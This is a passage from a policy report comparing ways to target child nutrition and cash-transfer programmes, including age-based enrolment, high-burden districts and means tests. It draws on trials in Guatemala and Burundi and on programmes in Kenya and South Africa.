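| Every child outside the richest fifth | 320,000 | 92,400 | 3.5 |

Supplements for children under two should prevent stunting, so a healthy six-month-old should receive them too. Covering every child under two looks weak in the table because age does not identify the children who are already stunted. In South Asia, selecting by age made fewer errors than selecting by wealth, and in nine African countries a simple scorecard of age and family make-up did almost as well as a proxy means test.

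Two trials that randomly assigned whole communities support wider coverage. In the Guatemalan department of Alta Verapaz, any woman in the programme's communities could enrol when she became pregnant. Families received rice, beans, oil and a corn-soy flour, lessons on feeding and hygiene, and better access to health services. The programme reduced stunting, according to *PROCOMIDA, a Food-Assisted Maternal and Child Health and Nutrition Program*. Half of the department's children under five were stunted, but fewer than one household in ten reported even moderate hunger, so a score trained to predict hunger would have selected very few families there.

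Leroy, Olney and colleagues (2020) found that a similar programme in Burundi reduced wasting among children under two (*Tubaramure, a Food-Assisted Integrated Health and Nutrition Program, Reduces Child Wasting*). They surveyed about 2,620 children in each round between 2010 and 2012. Both programmes combined food with lessons and health care, so the trials do not show what food alone would achieve.

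*The cost of improving nutritional outcomes through food‐assisted maternal and child health* reports the costs of both programmes and that the Guatemalan one served nearly 53,000 mothers and their children. It measured the cost per beneficiary for each percentage point of stunting prevented, according to *Systematic review of economic evaluation of early-life nutrition interventions*. The Guatemalan study compared the programme with the usual services. Neither study compared open enrolment with enrolling only low-scoring mothers, so they show that serving everyone at this age can work, but not that it is cheaper than selecting some.

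**Every household in high-burden districts.** In the table, serving the whole North costs about as much per stunted child as ranking by wealth, but it leaves out the other two regions. This rule suits districts where need is common. For evictions, Mashiat and colleagues found that targeting individuals usually did better than targeting whole areas, even in a highly segregated city.

Kenya's Hunger Safety Net Programme selected households in four northern counties where almost everyone lived in extreme poverty. Officials spent about $10 million surveying 380,000 households, or $26 each. If they enrolled a fifth of those households, the survey cost about $130 per enrolled household. Exclusion error was 70%, compared with 80% for a lottery. Paying everyone in fewer places, or drawing lots, would have left more money for benefits.

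The Guatemalan programme combined age with location, since it worked in the department with the largest share of households in the country's poorest fifth. In the three-region example, the same combination would serve every child under two in the North with 40,000 places, half the original budget. The other 40,000 places could serve half of the under-twos in the South.

A weak score is good enough for covering everyone except the richest, because few of the worst-off look rich. With an R² of 0.25 and places for 80% of people, the formula gives a recall of 96% for the worst-off fifth. The Nepalese figures imply a lower recall of about 88% for undernutrition, because undernourished children are more likely than poor children to live in households ranked as rich.

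The best evidence comes from South Africa, whose Child Support Grant uses a simple income test to exclude better-off families and reaches 71% of its intended category. Kidd and Athias found no measurable exclusion among the poorest fifth, while Mongolia's universal benefit missed 1% of the same group. The South African result comes from a household survey, not a trial, and the grant tests income instead of using a predicted score. South African officials can check at least some incomes, which is much harder where most people work informally. The rule in the table would also save only a fifth of the places, so it suits a government that can already afford to serve most children.
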